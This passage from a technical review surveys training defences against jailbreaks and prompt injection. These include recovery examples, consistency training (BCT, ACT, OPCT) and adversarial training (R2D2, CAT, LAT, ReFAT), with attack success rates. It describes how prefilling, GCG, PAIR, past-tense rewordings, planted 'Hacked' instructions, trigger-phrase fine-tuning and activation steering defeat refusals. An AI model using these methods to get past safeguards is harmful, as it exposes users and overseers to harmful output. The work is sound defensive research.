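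As evidence, they counted base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Harmful answers had more of these than harmless ones, about 45 against 30 at the earliest positions and 35 against 25 later on. In another test, they lowered the scores of such tokens as Llama-3.1-8B generated text. This cut the success rate of four-token prefilling attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most tests of general ability.

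The second result shows that pushing a chat model further from its base model can restore refusals, which could be useful in practice, but it does not show that weak gradients caused the problem. The counts are also hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to one, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. And the counts are highest at the start of the answer, where safety training is supposed to have been most complete.

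Recovery examples for 256 requests were enough to make Llama-2 refuse after nearly all the harmful openings in the test. This is easier to explain if earlier training lacked refusals at later positions than if those positions were hard to train, because then so few examples should have had little effect. Weak gradients may still contribute to the problem, but they did not prevent the model from learning once it had the right examples.

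### What later fine-tuning removes

Many developers fine-tune a released model for their own purposes. Qi and colleagues tested whether recovery examples made refusals more likely to survive this fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the original and augmented versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on six datasets and measured how often each gave harmful answers.

| Data used for later fine-tuning | Original model | Augmented model |
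|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The trigger-phrase test included the phrase in the request, while the other tests used plain harmful requests. Recovery examples prevented most of the accidental damage from harmless data but gave only limited protection against deliberate attacks. Bach and colleagues also found that augmentation reduced accidental damage. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, 21.4% of the original Llama-2 model's answers were harmful, compared with 4.4% of the augmented model's.

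The result is very different when the test includes a harmful opening. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the augmented Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Fifty training steps cut its refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. The models and training settings differed, but the tests also measured different behaviours. A model can still refuse a plain request after losing the ability to stop halfway through an answer.

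Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training conflict, because ordinary examples teach the model to continue smoothly while recovery examples teach it to change course suddenly. The original recipe also took its harmless instructions from Alpaca, but mixed them with recovery examples throughout. Developers who fine-tune an augmented model may therefore need to include some recovery examples in their own data.

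Qi and colleagues also tried a different protection, which penalises large changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens during later fine-tuning. Training the original model on harmful answers raised its rate of harmful answers to only 4.6% with this penalty, compared with 88.9% without it. That fits the idea that ordinary refusals depend on the first few tokens. But the penalty helps only when the developer controls the fine-tuning, as it does for a commercial service. An attacker who has downloaded the model can fine-tune it without the penalty.

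### How much depends on the training objective

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested recovery examples with several training objectives. For each objective, the model trained with recovery examples resisted prefilling much better than the one trained without them. The benefit was smaller for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

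Their explanation concerns when DPO stops learning. Let r_s be the new probability of the safe answer divided by its probability before training, and r_h the same ratio for the harmful answer. The strength of each DPO update is proportional to

r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β),

where β is a setting, equal to 0.5 in these experiments. Suppose training has cut the harmful answer's probability to a ten-thousandth of its old value but has not made the refusal any likelier. The formula then gives about 0.01, so learning has almost stopped, although the model is no more likely to refuse than before. Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the refusal itself.

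Zhao and colleagues' method, DOOR, therefore combines supervised training on recovery examples with a second objective that lowers the probability of harmful answers. A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on tokens that mark the turn to a refusal, such as "cannot". The table gives attack success rates and over-refusal for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Over-refusal |
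|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement against prefilling. Lowering the probability of harmful answers helped more against GCG and AutoDAN. Over-refusal barely changed with recovery examples alone, and rose by about three points with W-DOOR. Zhang and colleagues also found no increase for Gemma-2-9B on the same set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, with the rate going from 14.0% to 12.8%. They report that it rose for Llama-2.

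All the attacks in this table except prefilling were weaker than they could have been, because Zhao and colleagues optimised the GCG and AutoDAN prompts on the original model and reused them on every trained version. These are static tests, so a cut from 30.7% to 14.3% is weaker evidence than the similar cut that Qi and colleagues measured with newly optimised strings. On Gemma-2-2B, recovery examples reduced the success rate of prefilling from 34.6% to 1.0%, but that of the reused GCG prompts only from 19.0% to 15.6%.

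Multi-turn attacks start with harmless questions and become more harmful over several messages. The Llama-3 test contained 94 such conversations, so the change from 52.1% to 51.1% is a difference of one conversation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the change was small because the training data contained no long conversations. The test conversations were also fixed in advance, with replies from the original model.

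A developer who tested recovery examples only against prefilling would greatly overestimate how much they improve robustness. In Zhao and colleagues' results, recovery examples cut the success of prefilling on Llama-3 by 87% and that of multi-turn attacks by 2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that success at prefilling is a reliable indicator of overall robustness, because the training methods ranked similarly under different attacks, but a consistent ranking is weak evidence of how robust any of the models is.

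### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, so an attacker may be able to supply the start of the reasoning instead. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies the idea of recovery examples to this setting. Its method, RECAP, adds flawed reasoning to part of the training data:

1. For a harmful request, a model with weak or no safety training writes reasoning that leads towards compliance. For a harmless request, the added reasoning is overly cautious.
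2. The model in training receives this passage as the start of its own reasoning and continues from there.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards a good final answer, which the model can usually reach only by abandoning the flawed reasoning.

RECAP supplies harmful openings that a model rarely produces in ordinary reinforcement learning and trains the model to recover from them. It also trains the model to recover from overly cautious passages, which should discourage over-refusal. Developers need the added passages only during training, and the paper reports that the benefits carry over to ordinary use without them.

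RECAP is closer to augmentation than to adversarial training. The model learns from its own continuations, which change as it improves. But the flawed passages come from other models, and no step searches for the passage that would most mislead the current model.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how flawed openings affect models without this training. They used 313 harmful requests and checked whether the reasoning identified the harm and turned away from it, and whether the final answer was safe. The models whose names start with DS are smaller models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1.

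| Model | Reasoning recognises harm, normal | Reasoning recognises harm, flawed opening | Safe answer, normal | Safe answer, flawed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 99.0% | 97.8% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1% | 52.1% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 53.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 65.8% | 32.9% | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 49.8% | 39.3% | 53.0% | 50.2% |

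Flawed openings did much more damage to the reasoning than to the final answers. The model starts its answer after the reasoning ends, which gives it another chance to refuse. An attacker can remove that chance by writing the opening of the answer. If the attacker can read the reasoning, a safe final answer may not be enough, because the reasoning may already contain the harmful information.

Zhou and colleagues criticise RECAP for rewarding only the final answer, which gives the model no direct incentive to reason safely. Their method, SARA, also rewards reasoning that recognises the harm, and uses RECAP's flawed openings in half of its training data. They report that SARA made reasoning and answers considerably more consistent, both in normal use and after flawed openings.

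However, the same procedure generated the flawed openings for both training and testing. The prefilling test therefore measures recovery from a kind of flaw already covered in training, and is narrower than the original test on Llama-2, where different models wrote the training and test openings. A worst-case test would have to search for the reasoning that most reliably leads the trained model to comply.

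## Consistency training: the same prompt pairs, two objectives, two outcomes

The protection from augmentation can depend on the training objective as well as the examples. Consistency training makes this easy to test. It trains a model to treat an altered prompt as it treats the plain version. Researchers have trained the same models on the same prompt pairs with two different losses, then compared how well the resulting models resisted fixed attacks and attackers trained against each defended model.

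### Two losses for one pair of prompts

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of applying consistency training to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. One used an existing loss on the model's answers, and the other used a new loss on its internal calculations.

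Let c be a plain harmful request and w the same request inside a jailbreak. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) first has the original model answer c. Call this answer y, with tokens y₁ to y_T. BCT then trains the model to give the same answer to w by minimising

−[log P(y₁ | w) + log P(y₂ | w, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | w, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)].

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the original model refuses c, BCT trains it to refuse w in the same words.

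Activation Consistency Training (ACT) doesn't use answers at all. At every layer, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Write h(p)[l, t] for the hidden state at layer l and token t when the model reads prompt p, and h₀ for the same quantity in the original model. ACT minimises

the average of ‖h(w)[l, t] − h₀(c)[l, t]‖² over all layers l and shared tokens t,

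where the shared tokens are those at the end of the two prompts that match exactly. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching every position, but training became unstable.

An experiment without any training suggested that this could work. Copying the hidden states for c into a small Gemma 2 model as it processed w raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce those states itself. The hidden state of the last shared token determines the first token of the answer. Later tokens can attend to the shared positions, but also directly to the jailbreak text, so even a perfect match on the shared tokens would not guarantee the same answer.

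AugMix's consistency loss pulls several predictions towards their average, whereas BCT and ACT use the original model's response to the plain prompt as a fixed target. BCT and ACT can therefore only spread behaviour that the original model already has. If that model answers the plain request harmfully, consistency training can make the problem worse, as Africa and Mani (2026) argue in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

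### BCT does better against fixed jailbreaks

For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the starting model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. These were known failures of the starting model, and the researchers did not search for new ones during training.

For each model, the table shows the attack success rate on clearly harmful requests from ClearHarm with jailbreaks added, and the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts the model answered.

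| Model | ASR, original | ASR, ACT | ASR, BCT | Harmless answered, original | Harmless answered, ACT | Harmless answered, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
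| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model, but it also caused more over-refusal, most of all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained no harmless prompts that looked harmful, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would help.

Much of BCT's benefit may come simply from pairing jailbreaks with refusals. When the refusals came from the previous generation of models, the ASR was higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash (11.2%) but much lower on Gemma 3 4B (3.9%).

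The two losses also changed the models in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the hidden states for plain and altered prompts further apart, while ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on both losses at once gave about the same results as BCT alone.

Some of the test jailbreaks were absent from the training data, but all of these tests were static.

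### Prompt injection on Qwen3-8B

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) added the missing adaptive tests, using five reasoning models trained with BCT and ACT. Static and adaptive results differed most for prompt injection.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in text that the model handles for somebody else, such as a web page or an email, and succeeds if the model follows that instruction. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user's request is harmless, so the model should carry it out and ignore the planted instruction, which may itself be harmless. In the adaptive test, for example, an attack succeeded if the model's answer began with "Hacked". A program can check this, which avoids most of the judging problems that affect jailbreak tests.

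The training data contained 500 harmless examples and 500 prompt pairs in which the altered prompt had an instruction planted by one of two simple recipes. For ACT, the plain and altered prompts shared only about six tokens at the end, mostly formatting markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. BCT, by contrast, trained on the model's entire answer to the plain prompt, including hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning.

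For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of each model. Each attacker was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that made about 19,200 attempts on 100 training tasks. It then had eight attempts at each of 108 new tasks, and a task counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

On Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks succeeded 45.4% to 73.9% of the time against the original model, depending on the benchmark, and 0.4% to 4.0% of the time after BCT. But the adaptive attacker still broke 102 of 108 tasks (94.4%) after BCT, compared with 104 (96.3%) on the original model. After ACT, fixed attacks succeeded 0.7% to 2.7% of the time, and the adaptive attacker broke 59.3% of tasks.

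On AlpacaFarm, the benchmark used for both tests, BCT let through 2.5% of fixed attacks. Eight independent attempts at that rate would break about 18% of tasks, so most of the rise to 94.4% must come from better attacks rather than extra attempts. A developer who tested only against the fixed attacks would have concluded that both methods had nearly solved the problem.

The next table compares the fixed and adaptive tests on AlpacaFarm for all five models. The fixed figures are averages over four types of attack with one attempt each, while the adaptive test allows eight attempts.

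| Model | BCT, fixed | BCT, adaptive | ACT, fixed | ACT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 80.6% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 57.4% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 42.6% | 34.2% | 49.5% |

On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods blocked nearly all the fixed attacks and failed almost completely against the adaptive one. A second appendix table covering the same tests lists both adaptive rates for this model as 100%, and the rate for BCT on Phi-4-reasoning as 41.7% instead of 42.6%. The Phi-4 figures may come from a different calculation, since 49.5% of 108 tasks is not a whole number. These discrepancies do not change the overall pattern.

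A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is broken. After BCT, Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on ordinary tasks without any attack fell from 69.6% to 6.7%, so BCT's apparent advantage over ACT on this model means little. ACT made GPT-OSS-20B harder to attack than BCT did, but the ACT model resisted the attack and completed the user's task at least once in eight attempts on only 39.8% of tasks, compared with 68.5% for BCT. The best evidence that ACT protects better comes from the two Qwen3 models, where it also did at least as well as BCT on the user's tasks.

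### Jailbreaks: a smaller gap and a weaker attacker

For the jailbreak experiments, Shah and colleagues used about 100 prompt pairs per model, along with 100 harmless prompts. Each pair consisted of a harmful request and a rewritten version that drew a harmful answer from the original model. Some of the rewrites came from published PAIR attacks, and a language model generated others.

The adaptive attacker this time was a seven-billion-parameter language model. It trained on 15 requests with about 1,800 attempts. In the test, it had 40 attempts at each request, split into eight sessions of five. Within a session, it could read the target's replies and their scores before trying again. The static test used one fixed jailbreak for each of 98 requests.

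| Model | Original, fixed | Original, adaptive | BCT, fixed | BCT, adaptive | ACT, fixed | ACT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 51.0% | 36% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 18.4% | 30% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 14.3% | 57% | 11.2% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 0.0% | 1% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 0% |

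ACT clearly outperformed BCT against the adaptive attacker on four models and matched it on GPT-OSS-20B. This reverses the order Irpan and colleagues found. Results against fixed jailbreaks were mixed. Shah and colleagues write that the remaining attack success rate was uniformly lower with ACT, but their appendix shows that BCT did better on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning.

The adaptive attacker did worse than fixed jailbreaks against Qwen3-1.7B trained with BCT. It broke 36% of requests in 40 attempts, while a single fixed jailbreak per request had broken 51%. A worst-case attacker would do at least as well as the fixed jailbreaks on the same requests, because it could use them as its first attempts. The true worst-case rate for this model is therefore probably at least 51%. The adaptive attacker also had a lower success rate in prompt injection on GPT-OSS-20B trained with ACT, where 39.3%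 of fixed attacks succeeded but the adaptive attacker broke only 37.0% of tasks in eight attempts.

The attacker may also have overfit to its training requests. Against BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, it succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had trained on but only 6% of the others. A real attacker could train on the requests they want answered. The pattern didn't hold for BCT on Qwen3-8B, where the attacker succeeded on 20% of its training requests and 31% of the others.

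The different numbers of attempts also make an increase in the jailbreak results hard to interpret. BCT's rise from 18.4% to 30% on Qwen3-8B could come from adaptation, from the 39 extra attempts, or from both. Separating these effects would require trying 40 different fixed jailbreaks on every request.

ACT's result on the same model is more impressive. The attacker made 3,400 attempts on 85 requests it had not trained on, and none succeeded. But this attacker did worse than old prompts elsewhere, so it may have missed weaknesses here too.

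### What the shared data rules out

The BCT and ACT models were trained on the same prompt pairs, so differences in the altered prompts cannot explain why one resisted adaptive attacks better than the other. The training loss affects how much robustness a model gains from augmented data, and the loss that works better against fixed attacks may work worse against adaptive ones.

For prompt injection, Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the same 500 pairs using SecAlign, a defence based on direct preference optimization. It let through 56.5% of fixed AlpacaFarm attacks, compared with 2.5% for BCT and 0.7% for ACT. They caution that SecAlign was not designed for reasoning models, and their version also left out the harmless examples.

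The comparison between BCT and ACT doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's training settings for each model but mostly used the same settings for BCT. ACT could also run for up to 70 passes over the data, whereas most BCT models trained for four to six. Better settings might have improved BCT. This difference in tuning could be one reason the two papers rank the methods differently, along with the change to reasoning models and new attacks.

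### Inserting compliant reasoning

Shah and colleagues suspected that BCT had taught the models to refuse only after their own safe reasoning. They collected jailbreaks that had worked on each original model and copied the reasoning that led to the harmful answer. They then inserted this reasoning into the responses of the BCT and ACT versions and let them write only the final answer.

All five ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time. BCT models lost much of their protection and often followed the inserted reasoning to a harmful answer. The ACT version of Qwen3-8B did similarly well in two harder tests. When it could continue the inserted reasoning, it wrote 342 more tokens on average before turning towards a refusal, and refused 95% of the time. When the attacker also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer, it refused all 82 requests.

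This is surprising, because ACT's training data contained no harmful reasoning or openings to recover from. A likely explanation is that ACT changes the hidden states just before the reasoning starts, which can still affect every later token. BCT instead trains the model to produce a particular chain of reasoning and answer, so replacing the reasoning removes part of what the refusal depended on.

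The inserted reasoning came from the original model, and nobody searched for reasoning that would best mislead the ACT version. Shah and colleagues also counted refusals with an automatic rule rather than checking how harmful each answer was.

### Lower knowledge scores and open weights

ACT's extra protection against jailbreaks came with a larger loss of general knowledge. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

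| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.1% | 80.7% | 75.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9% | 73.5% | 70.1% |

ACT caused a drop of 2.7 to 7.9 points, and BCT a drop of 0.4 to 2.4. MMLU is also a poor measure of over-refusal because its questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the ACT models would refuse in ordinary use.

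These attackers could only write text and read replies. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, which they acknowledge might succeed. They also did not test whether the protection survives later fine-tuning.

One of their experiments suggests that access to the weights could matter a great deal. At each layer, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states of the ACT and original versions of Qwen3-8B at the shared tokens. When they subtracted a large multiple of these differences from the ACT model's hidden states as it ran, its refusal rate on jailbreaks fell from about 96% to 1.2%. They read a sample of the answers and confirmed they were harmful.

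No prompt had broken this same model in 3,400 attempts. Anyone who could download both versions could repeat the calculation without further training. The method also worked on Qwen3-1.7B, but on Gemma-4-E4B the ACT version still refused 98% of jailbreaks.

Adding the directions to the original Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect, making it refuse every jailbreak and about 21% of harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that much of what ACT teaches this model is a single, roughly linear change.

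### Training on the model's current answers

BCT's target answers stay the same throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced them with answers that the model writes during training. Their method, OPCT, has the current model answer the jailbreak w and compares the probability of each token yₜ with its probability after the plain request c:

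log P(yₜ | w, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P₀(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where P₀ is the original model. Suppose the current model gives an agreeing first word a probability of 90% after the jailbreak, but the original model gives it only 0.1% after the plain request. The difference is about 6.8, and training pushes the model away from that word. As the model changes, so do the answers it learns from, but the jailbreaks stay fixed.

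Han and colleagues also used 100 jailbreak pairs and a similar adaptive attacker with 40 attempts per request. On Qwen3-8B, the attacker succeeded on 12.0% of requests after BCT and 1.2% after OPCT. On Qwen3-4B, the rates were 16.9% and 0.0%. The methods hardly differed on fixed jailbreaks, which had success rates of at most 4.1% on either model. The adaptive rates come from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 4% for BCT on Qwen3-8B and 12% on Qwen3-4B.

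Han and colleagues' BCT results for Qwen3-8B are much lower than the 18.4% and 30% that Shah and colleagues report. The two teams used different judges and training settings, and Han and colleagues required a higher score before counting an answer as harmful. Both teams still found that, on this model, BCT looked better against fixed jailbreaks than against the adaptive attacker.

OPCT preserved other abilities better than BCT, but not always well. GPT-OSS-20B's score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, and to 88.4% after OPCT. The adaptive attacker never succeeded against that BCT model, but a model this damaged may be unable to give any useful answer. On Qwen3-8B, both methods cut the maths score by more than 20 points.

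### An attack from which ACT cannot learn

ACT's advantage disappears when the training pairs contain prefilling attacks. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) paired harmful requests with the same requests followed by a harmful opening to the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the request's hidden states are already identical with and without the opening, and ACT has nothing to correct.

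They adapted BCT to this problem by training the model to make the same predictions after every token of the supplied opening as it would at the start of its answer to the plain request. If the model normally refuses the request, it is thus trained to be able to begin a refusal at any point in the opening, much as it would be with safety recovery examples.

On Llama-3.1-8B, prefilling raised compliance above the rate for the plain request by 52% before training, 50% after ACT and 0% after BCT. On Gemma-3-27B, the increase was 36% before training, 80% after ACT and 0% after BCT, although another table in the paper gives Gemma's starting figure as 52%.

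This does not contradict ACT's success against inserted reasoning, because the models in that experiment had trained on rewritten requests, which do change the hidden states that ACT compares. The choice of loss therefore has to suit where the training alterations appear.

BCT's perfect score comes from 50 fixed prefilling attacks, and Gautam and colleagues did not train an attacker to find better openings.

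## Adversarial training of language models, and what it misses

Augmentation and consistency training mostly use a fixed set of harmful prompts, even as the model changes. Adversarial training searches for new failures as the model learns. In image recognition, this gave far better worst-case accuracy than augmentation. For language models, the search takes a lot of compute, and a model trained this way can still fail on prompts the search did not cover.

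### Training against a changing pool of GCG strings

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which trains a model against GCG. The main obstacle is the compute needed to generate the attacks. An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly along the gradient, but text has no halfway point between two tokens. GCG therefore uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps, and must then run the model on each candidate to find which swap helps. Producing one string against a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Generating eight new strings for each of R2D2's 500 training steps would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

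R2D2 saves time by improving old strings instead of starting again. It keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with attack strings and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight requests from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
3. Update the model using the improved strings and some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the strings stay varied.

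Let x be a request with its attack string, t the agreeing answer that GCG aims for, and s a fixed refusal. Training minimises

−log(1 − P(t | x)) − log P(s | x) + the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.

The first term makes the agreeing answer less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every attack they tried succeeded less often on the R2D2 model than on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built from the same base, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP.

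They also found that GCG could no longer make the agreeing answer likely, even with more steps. This shows that the search had become harder, but it doesn't rule out the existence of a damaging prompt.

### Rewordings that got past R2D2

Andriushchenko and Flammarion included R2D2 in their tests of past-tense requests. With GPT-4 as the judge, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 23% of direct requests, and to 98% when the attacker could try 20 past-tense rewordings of each. The model had been trained against a compute-intensive gradient-based search, yet it failed on a rewording that anyone could type. Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes failed similarly when an adversary rotated the picture.

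The size of the increase is uncertain. With the Llama-3 judge, the rise was from 21% to 56%, and some of it may come from the extra tries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also did not test the same model without R2D2, so their result does not show that adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to rewording.

The past tense itself may not have been the main problem, since future-tense rewordings succeeded on 94% of requests to R2D2, almost as many as past-tense ones. They worked far less often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however. Both kinds of rewording also turn commands into questions.

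Datasets of harmful requests consist largely of commands, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse commands in general. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same happened with harmful requests. On 40 harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, R2D2 answered only 42.5%, while Zephyr-7B answered all of them.

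Xhonneux and colleagues found that politely phrased harmful requests succeeded 12.5% of the time on R2D2 and 52.5% on Zephyr-7B. They note that the automatic judge missed several harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher. Still, politeness alone probably doesn't explain the 98% success rate of past-tense requests.

### Moving the search to embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which takes much less compute. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. CAT alters these numbers directly, so it can follow the gradient as attacks on images do.

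For a harmful request x, CAT adds a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token, with the size of δᵢ limited to a small value ε. Ten gradient steps choose the changes that make a harmful answer a most likely. Training then minimises

−log P(s | x + δ) + log P(a | x + δ) − log P(y′ | x′),

where s is again a refusal and y′ is a helpful answer to a harmless request x′. Cut-offs stop either of the first two terms from dominating.

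Most of the altered embeddings do not correspond to any real token, so an ordinary user could not type them. The method helps only if resistance to these artificial changes carries over to real text. On Mistral-7B, it carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN. Training cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to zero. But PAIR, which rewrites the request in natural language, still succeeded on 77.5% of requests, down from 90%.

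CAT's effect on PAIR varies between models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports that on Vicuna-7B, CAT cut PAIR's average success rate from 64.4% to 7.8% and GCG's from 84.6% to 12.6%.

The search accounts for most of the gain against GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues also tested CAPO, a variant of CAT that trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 points. The same training without altered embeddings lowered it by 2.5 points, or one request out of 40.

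They estimate that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack string, while CAT needs 20 to attack one request. Over a full training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, roughly 700 times CAT's total of about 234,000. The R2D2 figure uses the settings in its published code, with 2,000 training steps and 32 attacked requests per step. With the smaller settings described in *HarmBench*, R2D2 would need about 10 million passes, still more than 40 times CAT's total.

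The difference in dollar cost is smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a seven-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

### Moving the search to hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters hidden states instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) altered the hidden states for the request, but not those for the answer, at four layers, and limited the size of the change at each. They used a gradient search to find changes that made a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. As in CAT, they trained the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

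The table compares refusal training of Llama-3-8B with the same training plus a search over both embeddings and hidden states. It shows attack success rates and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Training | Prefilling | PAIR | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 13.5% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with search | 6.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

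The search halved the remaining success rate of prefilling, although training never altered the opening of an answer, and reversed the increase in PAIR's success rate. However, refusal training without a search had already stopped most GCG attacks. This version of refusal training makes harmful answers less likely as well as making refusals more likely, which may explain why it worked so well. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge counted may be false positives, so small differences between these rates mean little.

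By their estimate, the search made training about nine times as expensive as refusal training alone. R2D2 was more than 6,500 times as expensive.

### Replacing the search with a calculated direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, avoid the search. Their method, ReFAT, relies on their finding that successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates all shifted a harmful request's hidden states towards those of harmless requests.

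At each layer, let d be the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the last token of the prompt. Let u be d scaled to length one. ReFAT removes this direction from a hidden state h by calculating

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

The model then has to refuse without its clearest internal signal that the request is harmful. With H for the original hidden states, H′ for the altered ones and p for the share of harmful examples that ReFAT alters, training minimises

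−p · log P(s | H′) − (1 − p) · log P(s | H) − log P(y′ | x′).

ReFAT recalculates d every four training steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary refusal training but no extra backward passes. It falls between augmentation and adversarial training because it adjusts to the current model but doesn't search for failures.

Yu and colleagues argue that removing this direction approximates the worst possible change to the hidden states. Their evidence is that directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random ones. This is a weak test, because random changes do little damage in a space with so many dimensions, as with noise in images. A gradient search would have been a much stronger comparison.

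### Refusal training and adversarial training compared

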